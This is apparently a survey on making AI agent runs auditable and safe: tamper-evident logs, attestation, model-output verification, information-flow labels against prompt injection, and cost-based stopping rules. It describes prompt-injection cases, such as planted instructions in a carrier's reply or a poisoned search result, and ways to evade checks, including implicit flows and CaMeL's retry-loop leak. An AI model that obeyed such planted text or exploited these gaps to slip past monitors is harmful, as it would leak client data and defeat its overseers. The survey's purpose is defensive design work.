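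Say Monday's log had three records and Tuesday's has seven. The company supplies five hashes: one covering records 1 and 2 together, one each for records 3 and 4, one covering records 5 and 6 together, and one for record 7. The auditor recomputes Monday's root from the first two hashes, treating the later places in the tree as empty, and Tuesday's root from all five. If both roots match the signed checkpoints, she has verified, without seeing any records, that the first three are the same in both logs.

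The prototype is fast enough to log agent actions. On a single processor core it handled 1,750 events per second, enough for 175 runs of ten actions each, and it handled 10,500 per second when other hardware did the signing. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the tree also lets a logger delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. A company could therefore discard delivery records after six months while showing that the records behind a memory note still in use remain.

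### Witnesses against a log with two faces

The company could also keep two logs, showing the lawyer one in which the employee approved the email and the data-protection regulator one without the approval. Both logs have valid signatures, and each extends its own earlier checkpoints, so neither the lawyer nor the regulator can discover the other log from what they were given.

Comparing signed checkpoints can reveal whether a company has shown people contradictory versions of its log. In Crosby and Wallach's scheme, everyone who submits an event must immediately pass the resulting checkpoint to outside auditors, who compare them. Alternatively, the logger can publish its checkpoints where everyone sees the same ones. Two signed checkpoints that contradict each other are evidence against the company, because nobody else could have signed them.

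Later systems often give this job to witnesses, outside parties that sign a checkpoint only after verifying that it extends the last one they signed. A witness handles roots and proofs, never client data, so a trade association or an insurer could serve as the witness for many companies. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity, already uses Merkle trees in the way Crosby and Wallach describe.

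Each of these checks supports a narrow statement.

| Evidence | What it proves | What the company could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain whose final hash Keller received on Friday | The records are the same as on Friday | Edited them on Thursday |
| Valid signature | The holder of the key signed exactly this record | Signed a false record |
| Proof of membership | The record is in the log behind this checkpoint | Left it out of a later log |
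| Proof of consistency | The later log begins with the whole earlier one | Shown somebody else a different log |
| Witness's signature | The log extends every checkpoint this witness signed before | Never entered the action at all |

A tamper-evident log exposes tampering only if someone audits it. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and they point out that a log operator who knows which checkpoints nobody will audit can tamper with those freely. For a company's agent logs, finding that auditor may be harder than building the hash tree.

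### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

A valid signature shows who signed a record, but not whether the record is true or complete, so it matters who holds the key. An agent that held the key could sign the final message "I have replied to the client" even if it had sent no email, and the signature would still verify.

An agent that can run commands on a machine can probably read a key stored there, and an instruction planted in a tracking reply could direct even a non-malicious agent to do so. The recorder therefore needs its own process or machine, with a key that the agent's tools cannot reach. It should also record inputs and results from the traffic between the agent and its tools, not from the agent's account of them.

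Aegis, the tool that Nian and colleagues measured, has a recorder at that point, which intercepts each tool call before it runs. It extracts the text from the inputs, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds mentioned earlier comes from 1,000 consecutive calls, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of them.

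Cryptography accounts for very little of such delays. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a design that moves the checks on tool calls into the operating system's kernel. The design's hash-chained audit step takes 0.73 microseconds, about a tenth as long as its scan for suspicious patterns.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). The perfect score is weak evidence about attacks in general. Even if the 48 were a random sample of real attacks, the true miss rate could still be about 6 per cent. They were not a random sample, and an attacker who knows the scanner can rewrite an attack until it passes. *Governed MCP* cites a companion paper in which its pattern scan alone caught roughly 13 of 50 adversarial prompts. That result came from a different scanner and test set, but it shows how widely such scores can vary.

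At a false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent, a run of ten harmless calls would have about an 11 per cent chance of at least one wrongful stop if errors were independent. The harmless calls tested were database queries, file reads, API requests and text processing, so the rate for outgoing client emails could be quite different. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from their own tools and that independent replication would strengthen it.

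Even a well-placed recorder captures only what passes through it. If the agent runs an approved script and the script sends an email, the record shows the script's name and inputs but not the email itself. A recorder that the agent can't control is also still under the company's control, so the best check on the company is evidence it does not hold, such as the email in Keller's inbox or a tracking reply that the carrier signed before sending.

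### Two proposals for a common format

After a complaint, an organisation sometimes needs to find out who changed the agent. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which version of the model was live, which prompt template it used and who approved the release, but those facts are scattered across configuration files and email threads.

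Their audit trail puts technical events and human decisions in one chained log. Training, evaluation and deployment software reports events automatically. Managers use a command-line program to enter approvals, waivers and attestations (here, formal statements by a person), each with a reason and a scope. In the email case, such a trail might show that two weeks earlier an employee had approved a new instruction to "mention applicable discounts".

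Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library as a proof of concept. It writes each record to a text file with a SHA-256 hash of the record and the previous hash, and a verifier replays the chain and reports the first mismatch. Because the chain is unsigned, anyone who can write to the file can recompute it. They recommend signatures and outside timestamps for stronger deployments. They expect the overhead to be modest but give no measurements. They also concede that the trail proves the order of events but not that one caused another.

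One suggestion for organisations that will not share their logs is to publish signed pointers. A carrier could publish a signed reference to its reply along with a hash, and an auditor who later obtained the reply could confirm that it was the one referenced.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for recording agent runs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not an adopted standard. Its header has the label "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, listed no intended status. The August revision expires in February 2027.

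The draft requires every program to convert a record into one standard sequence of bytes before hashing it, because two programs may write the same record with its fields in a different order and so get different hashes. The August revision adds that, for high-risk systems, the recorder must log the authorisation before any action that changes something outside the agent, and log the outcome afterwards. The email would then have two entries, which would work much like the opening and closing markers described earlier. A log written entirely afterwards could show a refusal without proving that the check ran in time to block the action.

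Sharif allows an agent to record its own actions at the two lowest levels of trust, but at higher levels requires an independent component to record them and sign with its own key. This principle is right, but the steps for signing and verifying still call for the agent's key, so a verifier that follows them literally would reject the independent recorder's signatures. Sharif also argues that an independent recorder has "no incentive to omit or alter records", but a company under investigation does have that incentive if it runs the gateway that keeps the log.

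Deletion is another weakness. When an operator deletes a record under the GDPR's right to erasure, a "tombstone" replaces it and keeps the old hash so that the next record still links to it. But no later hash covers the tombstone's text, including the stated reason for the deletion. An operator could remove an inconvenient record, cite data protection, and leave a chain that a validator accepts. The draft's legal summary is also out of date. The August version still gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, which the Omnibus had postponed three weeks before.

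### Attesting the software

If the lawyer can't trust the company's recorder, she might still use hardware attestation to establish which program made the record. As the machine starts, a protected part of the hardware hashes each piece of software before it runs, then signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A remote checker verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of published software that someone has examined.

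Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding to process on an Apple device, is a deployed example. In the design Apple described in 2024, Apple records every production release of the server software in a public append-only log and publishes the releases for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, a phone encrypts it so that only servers whose attested software matches a log entry can decrypt it, which excludes any server running a secretly modified version.

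This provides unusually strong evidence of where data went, because the published software deletes each request after answering it and has no general-purpose logging. But that also leaves no records from which to reconstruct a run. A company with an agent would need to attest software that does keep records. The attestation would then show that the recorder was the published program, but not that the program was free of bugs or that the tool results it received were true.

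The signature can also be trusted only if the hardware is secure. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, describes a device costing under $1,000 that taps the connection between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract secret keys from protected environments on current Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys in some cases. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a suspected operator has.

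### Checking which model wrote the text

The record may name a model that did not write the email. A provider could save money by secretly serving a smaller model, or one whose weights it has rounded to four bits. An honest provider can fail the obvious test, which is to run the named model again on the saved context.

Random sampling is one reason a model can give different outputs for the same input. Saving the seed of the random-number generator, or always taking the most probable token, fixes this. Outputs can still differ because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, while subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order in which a graphics processor adds long lists of numbers can depend on how many other customers' requests it is handling. The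 resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and the text then continues differently.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". After they rewrote the calculations so that the order of operations no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

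Other work from 2025 accepts the noise and measures whether a difference is too large for noise to explain. The checker gives the model the saved context and the finished output together, which is much faster than generating the text again because the model can process all the tokens at once. In *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025), the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's largest internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, and in the paper's tests the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm.

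A fingerprint of this kind shows that the model processed the text, but not that it chose the words, since a provider could generate them with a cheaper model and then run the stated model over the result. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) closes much of this gap by fixing the random seed and testing whether each token is the one the stated model would have picked. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished four-bit models from the stated ones almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The provider does no extra computing, but the checker needs a trusted copy of the model.

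When a check requires the weights of a commercial model that keeps them secret, the provider or someone it trusts has to do the checking. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights, but it takes far more computation. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes.

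These checks could also expose an omission that a signature would not reveal. Suppose the tracking reply contained a planted instruction and the company removed it from the saved context before signing. The model would be unlikely to produce the recorded output from the shortened context, so the check would probably fail. The check could still miss a deletion that barely affected the output's wording.

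## Formal guarantees about where data can go

Hashes, signatures and replay can show that a record is genuine, but by the time anyone checks them, the email with Brandt's discount has already reached Keller. Information-flow control is meant to stop that email from being sent. The harness works out a label for the email from the labels of everything the model read, and checks that label before sending.

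Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, observed that most access controls govern who may open a file but not where its contents go afterwards. The company has the same problem, since its agent was entitled to read Brandt's note but not to pass the contents to Keller.

### Labels and how they combine

Denning's model has a set of classes of information, a relation that fixes which class may flow into which, and an operation that gives the class of a result computed from several inputs. With just two classes, public information may flow into a secret file, but secret information may not flow into a public one. A result takes the lowest class that all its inputs may flow into, known as their join, so a mixture of public and secret data is secret. In symbols, a value computed from a₁ to aₙ may go to b only if

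label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) ⊑ label(b)

where ⊔ is the join and ⊑ means "may flow to". Permitted flows chain together, so software can check a program one step at a time.

Denning's examples concern secrecy, but prompt injection makes trustworthiness matter too. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels each piece of data for both secrecy and trustworthiness. Trusted data may flow into untrusted data, and a mixture of the two is untrusted.

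In the email run, a customer record is secret and trusted, while the carrier's tracking page is public and untrusted. A draft that the model writes after reading both is secret because of the record and untrusted because of the page. If only public data may leave the company, the harness blocks the draft. The label is the same whether the draft contains "15 per cent", "the reduction we agreed" or nothing about prices, so the harness does not need to interpret the text.

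With only two levels of secrecy, however, the company could never send Keller's own data to Keller. So Costa and colleagues also use a finer label, the set of people allowed to read a piece of data. Only people who may read every source may read a text made from them, so the join of the labels is the intersection of the sets. For example, if staff and Keller may read Keller's record, and staff and Brandt may read the note about Brandt, then only staff may read a text made from both.

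Costa and colleagues' system checks two rules before a call or data leaves it. The trusted-action rule allows a call with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. The permitted-flow rule allows data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Suppose the harness has labelled the note about Brandt as trusted.

| What the model read before writing to Keller | Trust | Permitted readers | Trusted-action rule | Permitted-flow rule |
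|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller's record | Trusted | Staff, Keller | Pass | Pass |
| Keller's record, tracking page | Untrusted | Staff, Keller | Refuse | Pass |
| Keller's record, note about Brandt | Trusted | Staff | Pass | Refuse |
| All three | Untrusted | Staff | Refuse | Refuse |

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool send data out if it passes either rule. The paper reasons that an attacker cannot have caused a release that the agent decided on in a trusted context, so the user presumably wanted it. That reasoning fails for the third row, where nobody attacked the agent but its email mentioned the wrong client's discount. Requiring both rules would stop that email, but also the harmless one in the second row, which only adds a delivery date from the tracking page.

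### Two runs that must look the same

A system has non-interference if two runs that differ only in their secret inputs give the same public outputs. For example, an agent might run once with Brandt's discount at 15 per cent and once at 30, with everything else unchanged. If Keller, the carrier or anyone else outside can tell the runs apart, the discount has interfered with the public outputs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), by Denning and Peter Denning, describes a way to prove that a program's nonconfidential results cannot depend on confidential input. For trust, two runs that differ only in untrusted inputs must make the same trusted decisions, so that a planted instruction cannot change who receives the email. Because a language model samples its words at random, the comparison has to be between the probabilities of outputs, not single outputs.

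A log cannot establish confidentiality. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that confidentiality is defined by comparing two runs, while a reviewer has evidence about only one. Repeated testing cannot establish it either, because a finite sample never fully determines a probability distribution. The evidence has to be a proof about the software that runs the agent.

Such proofs are difficult because information can move without anyone copying it. Denning calls a direct transfer an explicit flow. An implicit flow occurs when a secret determines whether a step runs, so an observer learns something about the secret even when the step does not run. Denning reproduces a short program by Fenton that uses an implicit flow to leak a secret past labels that are updated only while the program runs. In the version below, the secret is whether Brandt has a discount, and two flags, A and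 B, start as "no" with public labels.

| Step | If Brandt has a discount | If Brandt has none |
|---|---|---|
| If Brandt has no discount, set A to "yes" | Skipped: A stays "no", public | A becomes "yes", secret |
| If A is "no", set B to "yes" | B becomes "yes", public | Skipped: B stays "no", public |

Either way, B ends with the correct answer and a public label. The harness raised A's label only if the step ran. Denning's remedy is to analyse the program before it runs and raise A's label whichever way the test goes.

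Agents can also leak data in this way in plain language. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who fills a shared page with true and invented records about someone and asks an agent to tidy it. The agent declines to delete the true records, so the attacker can identify them from what remains, even though the agent has written no secret text.

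### Planning without reading

The harmless email in the second row failed because the same model read the tracking page and decided to send. In the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. Another model, in quarantine, reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return a value. The harness stores such values in variables, and the planner sees only their names. From the employee's request alone, the planner could write:

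1. Look up Keller's order number and store it as ORDER.
2. Query the tracking service about ORDER and store the answer as REPLY.
3. Have the quarantined model find the delivery date in REPLY and store it as DATE.
4. Send Keller the text "Your order will arrive on" followed by DATE.

Even if REPLY contains an instruction to send the price history, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot send anything. The recipient and the sequence of calls are already fixed, so the harness can treat the decision to send as trusted even though DATE is not. The pattern protects the agent's actions but does not ensure that the data it passes on is true, because the quarantined model can still be fooled into returning a false date or an insult.

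This works because the plan is the same whatever the reply contains. Costa and colleagues call tasks with this property data-independent. "If the parcel is lost, offer a refund" is data-dependent, because the planner needs information from the reply to choose the next step.

In CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the planner writes its plan as a program, which can include conditions. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks a policy before sensitive calls. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that Fenton's trick works on CaMeL because the interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. In the paper's example, a program reveals whether a customer's balance is above a threshold.

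CaMeL can also leak data through its retry loop. When an attempt fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter starts a new one, and the interpreter does not track labels through that loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one yes-or-no answer about it. One such answer is tolerable, but twenty are enough to find any whole-number balance below a million. CaMeL censors the error messages passed between attempts, but there is no formal guarantee that this prevents the leak.

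Denning warned of a similar leak in 1976. A program could commit violations on purpose, and its owner could read the secret from the record of aborted operations. An audit record needs to include refused calls, so the list of refusals may need to be labeled secret.

A plan can also undo the separation between the models. In one test, with CaMeL's policy checks switched off, Garby and colleagues asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a small program that read each instruction and called the matching tool. The planner never saw the file, but whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions.

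FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner read hidden tool results when it needs to. The harness hides a result in a variable only if reading it would raise the label of the context. The planner can open the variable, but the context then keeps the higher label for the rest of the run. The planner can also ask the quarantined model for an answer of a restricted type, such as yes or no, and the label then records the type as well. A yes or no cannot contain a planted instruction, so a company might let the refund depend on one. However, an attacker who can change the answer to "yes" still gets the refund, because the restriction limits how much information gets through but not what effect it has. Costa and colleagues did not use restricted answers in their experiments.

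Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking guarantees *explicit secrecy*, a weaker property than non-interference. For any given sequence of steps, secret data cannot change what those steps write to public places. But the sequence itself may depend on the secret, so someone who can see which tools the agent called may learn something about the secret. They accept this risk because full non-interference would in effect bar the agent from making any publicly visible call once it might have read a secret. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and does not cover leaks through channels such as timing and the size of network messages.

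### A theorem about every program

Garby and colleagues set out to prove non-interference itself, for a small programming language called the LLMbda calculus. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The interpreter also labels the current point in the program, so anything that happens only because of a secret condition carries the secret's label. If a program under a secret condition tries to add to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the run, which blocks Fenton's trick. Programs can clear a conversation or copy it for a side task, so programmers can build the dual-model pattern when they need it.

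The main theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that have the model write code and then run it. It compares two starting points that look the same to an observer, such as two that differ in a discount the observer cannot see. If all runs finish, the observer sees each possible result with the same probability from both. Some runs loop forever or are stopped by a check, and whether this happens may depend on the secret. The statistical distance between the two sets of results, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If 10 per cent of runs fail to finish with one discount and 20 per cent with the other, the distance is at most 0.15.

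Even a run that a check has stopped can therefore reveal information, and a company that wrapped the interpreter in its own restart script would reintroduce the repeated leak found in CaMeL. Garby and colleagues' demonstration agent keeps its retries inside the language. It tests its plan on made-up data until the plan works, and only then uses the real account.

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorem. The proof covers the interpreter that actually calls the model, not an idealised version of it. It doesn't require the model to behave well, because even a hijacked model can only write programs that the interpreter controls. It does require the developer of the tool library to label every data source correctly and put a check at every sensitive exit. The proof also treats all data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation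 because real agents exchange data with outside systems.

Some tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, require untrusted data to become trusted. The language has an explicit command for this, *endorse*, which a reviewer can search for in the code. According to a further theorem, endorsing data cannot release secrets, whatever the attacker puts in the untrusted inputs. However, protection against planted instructions ends once the data is endorsed. Only two of 1,296 attacked test runs went wrong, and in both the agent had endorsed a file in which the attacker had replaced the payment instructions.

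### Deciding just before the call

FIDES relies on its tools' descriptions being trustworthy, which is a risky assumption when an agent picks up third-party tools and skills. PACE, by Li and colleagues, does not make this assumption. They consider two email skills with identical code, which sends whatever text the model supplies. One skill's description tells the model to fill in a fixed template, while the other's tells it to copy a password from the context. A reviewer who examines only the code and interface has the same evidence about both skills, and they prove that such a reviewer, if sound, must keep both under supervision. The theorem does not apply to a reviewer whose evidence distinguishes the two skills.

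PACE therefore makes its decision immediately before each tool call. It freezes the proposed call and adds it to a graph of where the run's data came from. If the call could have an unsafe effect, PACE looks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that it can cut so that no path leads from secret or untrusted data to that effect. It can cut only the new call's links, because earlier calls have already happened. In practice it usually has to remove an argument or block the call.

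A separate check compares the call's effects with permissions derived solely from the user's authenticated request. If the employee asked for a message to Keller, an email to anyone else fails this check, no matter how the agent came to propose it. The check complements labels, which can show that a call is free of untrusted influence but not that anybody asked for it.

Li and colleagues use non-interference as a standard of comparison but do not claim to achieve it. Their guarantee covers only paths that appear in the graph, and the check for disguised secrets recognises a fixed family of encodings, not paraphrases or translations. The proofs apply to a configuration in which every cut remains in place and PACE rechecks the final call. The experiments used a configuration that can restore a blocked call or send a repaired one without that recheck, so their good results are not evidence for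 the guarantee.

### Where the guarantees stop

A label protects data only as far as the harness carries it. If an approved script sends its own emails, no check applies to them. Labels can also be lost when an agent stores data in memory. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) describes an agent that stores a confidential revenue forecast and, three days later in a new session, copies it into a report. Labels kept only for the length of a session would be gone by then. The note about Brandt could lose its label in the same way. The LLMbda interpreter treats data without a label as public and trusted, so it fails open when a label is lost.

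Wrong labels do the same damage, and choosing the right ones is harder in a company than in a test. Costa and colleagues evaluated FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but no company has a list of where attacks will come from.

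Cautious labels, by contrast, spread too far. Once the planner has read one untrusted page, everything it then does in that context is treated as untrusted. In one AgentDojo task, the agent fetched a list of messaging channels it did not need, which lowered the trust level of its context. The set of permitted readers also shrinks as an agent reads more. An agent that has read the records of ten clients in one context cannot write to any of them, so the company would have to start a fresh context for each client. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive approach, which finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so that it gets a less restrictive label.

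When a check refuses a call, most designs can ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues distinguish approving a call from endorsing the data behind it. If an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential tool call, the user can approve ten calls or endorse the email once. Endorsing the email saves nine interruptions, but the user accepts ten actions without seeing any of them. Kolluri and colleagues offer no equivalent shortcut for secrecy, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

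Frequent prompts also lead people to approve without reading, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. In their design, the labels trigger the prompt, so an attacker cannot suppress it but might still influence the text the person reads. They leave designing a safer prompt to future work. Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, gives part of the release decision to a separate model call, which compares the proposed output with the protected records and sees nothing else. An attacker therefore has less opportunity to mislead that model than to mislead the agent. The proof can guarantee that the comparison takes place, but not that the model gets it right.

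### Preventing a flow and documenting it

The labels from a prevention system are also evidence if the harness logs them, though they are much better at ruling out a flow than at confirming one. Suppose the investigator finds that the email's label lists Keller as a permitted reader. If the labels were correct and the tracking sound, the text cannot have come from the note about Brandt. But if the label permits only staff, she knows only that something in the context was off limits to Keller. The agent may have read the note without using it.

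Tools that document flows try to establish what happened. NeuroTaint, by Cai and colleagues, searches a finished log for reworded content that reached a sensitive call, and tests whether the call would still have occurred without a suspect source. It can identify the document behind a leak, which a label often cannot. But its findings are judgements that may be wrong, and they come only after the leak.

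Cai and colleagues argue that FIDES misses cases in which untrusted text changes the agent's choice of tool without being copied. In one example, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to send the agent's results to an attacker's website. This criticism seems to conflict with the design Costa and colleagues describe, in which a planner that read the search result would have an untrusted context and the trusted-action rule would block the call. The record would still not show which sentence had caused the attempted call.

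### Is a narrow guarantee worth the cost?

A label check gives the same result however an attacker words the text. Most of the alternatives are probabilistic, such as training a model to ignore planted instructions, warning it in its prompt, or filtering its input. If a filter catches 99 per cent of attacks, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attacks broke a combination of two such defences every time and twelve others with similar ease.

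Shim and colleagues also argue that if the model decides when to apply a safeguard, an attacker can manipulate that decision. As one defence, they instructed the agent to seek consent whenever it received a request for information. The attacker invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and the agent did not seek consent because it did not recognise the invitation as a request. They conclude that the trigger for a check must lie outside the text an attacker can influence.

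Critics object that these designs make agents less useful. Kolluri and colleagues, who defend the designs, put the drop in completed AgentDojo tasks at up to 30 per cent. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and found that its checks roughly halved the number it completed. Part of the drop comes from how people compare the systems. Kolluri and colleagues point out that published comparisons usually give the protected agent no human help, but score the unprotected one as if a person had approved everything it did. Many real products ask for approval before every consequential action. An agent with labels needs to ask only when it cannot show that an action complies with the rules, so it may interrupt people less often than current products do.

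Better engineering will not remove all of the remaining loss. Several of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and do what it said. Such a task gives the file's author control over the agent, and no label can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. The guarantee barely restricts the agent in the delivery email task, because the steps do not depend on what the carrier replies. An agent that works through an inbox and does what the messages ask cannot have the same guarantee unless a person endorses one message after another. Even where the guarantee holds, it only prevents forbidden flows, so an email that gives Keller the wrong delivery date can pass every check.

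## Theory of safe failure when the context cannot be trusted

Label checks do not determine what the agent should do when the carrier's reply is missing or may be false. One of the oldest answers in computer security is to refuse anything not expressly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "fail-safe defaults" and listed it among eight design principles in 1975. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci reprints their reasoning and asks whether it still holds.

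The reasoning is that people are more likely to notice a missing entry in a list of allowed addresses than in a list of forbidden ones. Suppose the company lists the addresses the agent may write to, and someone forgets to add Keller. The harness refuses the email, and an employee probably hears about it the same day. If the company instead lists forbidden addresses and someone forgets one, the email goes out and perhaps nobody ever finds out.

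### Stopping safely and continuing safely

Massacci argues that the principle tacitly assumes people use the system to obtain information. Someone who is refused a file still has whatever they had before. But refusal is not always safe when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, attackers flooded a heating system's internet connection. The heaters kept rebooting to try to restore the connection, and this loop shut down the heating. Someone reconnected the system by hand behind a firewall only after a freezing week. An agent does both kinds of work, so refusal is not always safe for it either.

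Designers of automated cars had to face this problem early, because a car on a motorway must keep driving for a while to stop. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, explain that when the driving system can no longer cope, regulations require a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a standstill called the minimal risk condition. This is the least risky state available in the circumstances, but it may still be unsafe. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the same idea to walking robots, which should move into a position with bounded risk rather than simply cut power to their joints.

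*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused trouble. In 2023, about ten robotaxis halted at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, a stationary robotaxi in Austin reportedly obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a fatal shooting. Because the paper looked for stops that went wrong, its reports can't be used to estimate how often stopping prevents a crash, but they do show that a stop may harm other people.

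Restarting is a separate problem. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both confirm the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for a vehicle whose fault remains. A company can easily make the same omission when it writes a stop rule for its agent. Unless it also decides who may restart the agent and on what evidence, the next scheduled run may hit the same fault.

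### When acting is worth the risk

Whether to stop depends on how likely the action is to be right and on what each outcome is worth. Let p be the probability that the action is right. Acting gains B if it is right and loses L if it is wrong, while stopping costs c in either case. On average, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)L and stopping is worth −c. Acting is therefore better when

pB − (1 − p)L > −c

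which rearranges to

p > (L − c) / (B + L)

Suppose B = 1 and L = 99. For an agent that sends routine delivery news, the loss from a stop might be only 1, because an employee can send the email an hour later. The threshold is 98/100, or 0.98. For an agent that reorders medicine for a hospital ward that is running low, the loss from a stop might be 40, and the threshold falls to 59/100, or 0.59.

Suppose each agent has a 90 per cent chance of being right. Acting is then worth −9 on average for both agents. Stopping is worth −1 for the email agent and −40 for the order agent, so the email agent should stop and the order agent should act. If a vendor ships the same confidence threshold to every customer, it will therefore be wrong for some of them.

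The idea comes from the reject option in statistics, which lets a classifier decline to answer. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied decision theory to machines that read damaged print. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting a character and how errors fall as rejections rise. The usual modern form assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to an error and c to a rejection, so the classifier should answer only if its probability of being right is above 1 − c. This is the formula above with B = 0 and L = 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 80 per cent. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the rejection loss vary from case to case, which suits agents because stopping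 may do little harm at step 2 and much more at step 5.

It can be hard to compare the harm of disclosing a price list with the harm of a late parcel. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, study two ways to avoid specifying the cost of a rejection. The operator can cap the average loss on accepted cases and accept as many as possible, or fix the share of cases to accept and minimise the loss. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a threshold on the expected loss of each case. However, a cap on the average can allow individual cases that are much riskier than the cap. If 900 emails carry no risk and 100 carry a 1 per cent risk of a leak, the average risk is 0.1 per cent. An agent with a cap of 0.1 per cent could send them all, including the 100 whose risk is ten times the cap.

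All of this assumes that someone can estimate p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. If the email agent reports 99 per cent confidence but is right only 90 per cent of the time, it passes the 0.98 threshold, acts, and loses 9 on average, whereas stopping would have lost 1. Franc and colleagues show that a score need only rank the cases correctly, because an operator can set the threshold from test results. But test results are a poor guide when an attacker writes the text on which the model bases its confidence.

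### Missing context

If a search returns only three of a client's four contracts, the results can look complete. Some gaps leave signs, such as a skipped page number or a mention of a missing attachment, but a gap may leave none.

Suppose the agent looks up whether Keller has restricted deliveries, and the tool returns an empty list. This can mean no restrictions exist or that the search failed without reporting an error. Say one client in ten has a restriction. If 2 per cent of searches fail, about 0.2 per cent of empty lists are for clients with a restriction, and the agent can go ahead even with a threshold of 0.98. During an outage in which half of all searches fail, that share rises to about 5 per cent. The agent should then stop if its threshold is 0.98, but not if it is 0.59. An empty list looks the same with or without an outage, so the model cannot use it to determine which error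 rate applies.

The missing information has to come from the harness or the tool, because instructing the model to read more carefully will not supply it. A tool can report "no results" and "search failed" as different outcomes, return the number of matching documents along with the documents, and include the time of the last update.

### Forged context

A forged context is complete, but somebody has chosen what it contains. Suppose the carrier's reply includes the line "Keller's office now uses a new email address", followed by the address. Keller may really have changed addresses, or an attacker may have written the line. The agent should write to the new address in the first case and the old address in the second, even if it receives identical text in both.

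Any rule that decides only by reading that text picks the new address with some probability q, which is the same in both situations because the text is the same. The rule is right with probability q in the honest situation and at most 1 − q in the forged one. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so in at least one situation the rule is wrong at least half the time. A larger model or a sterner warning in the instructions cannot change this, because the input would still be the same in both situations.

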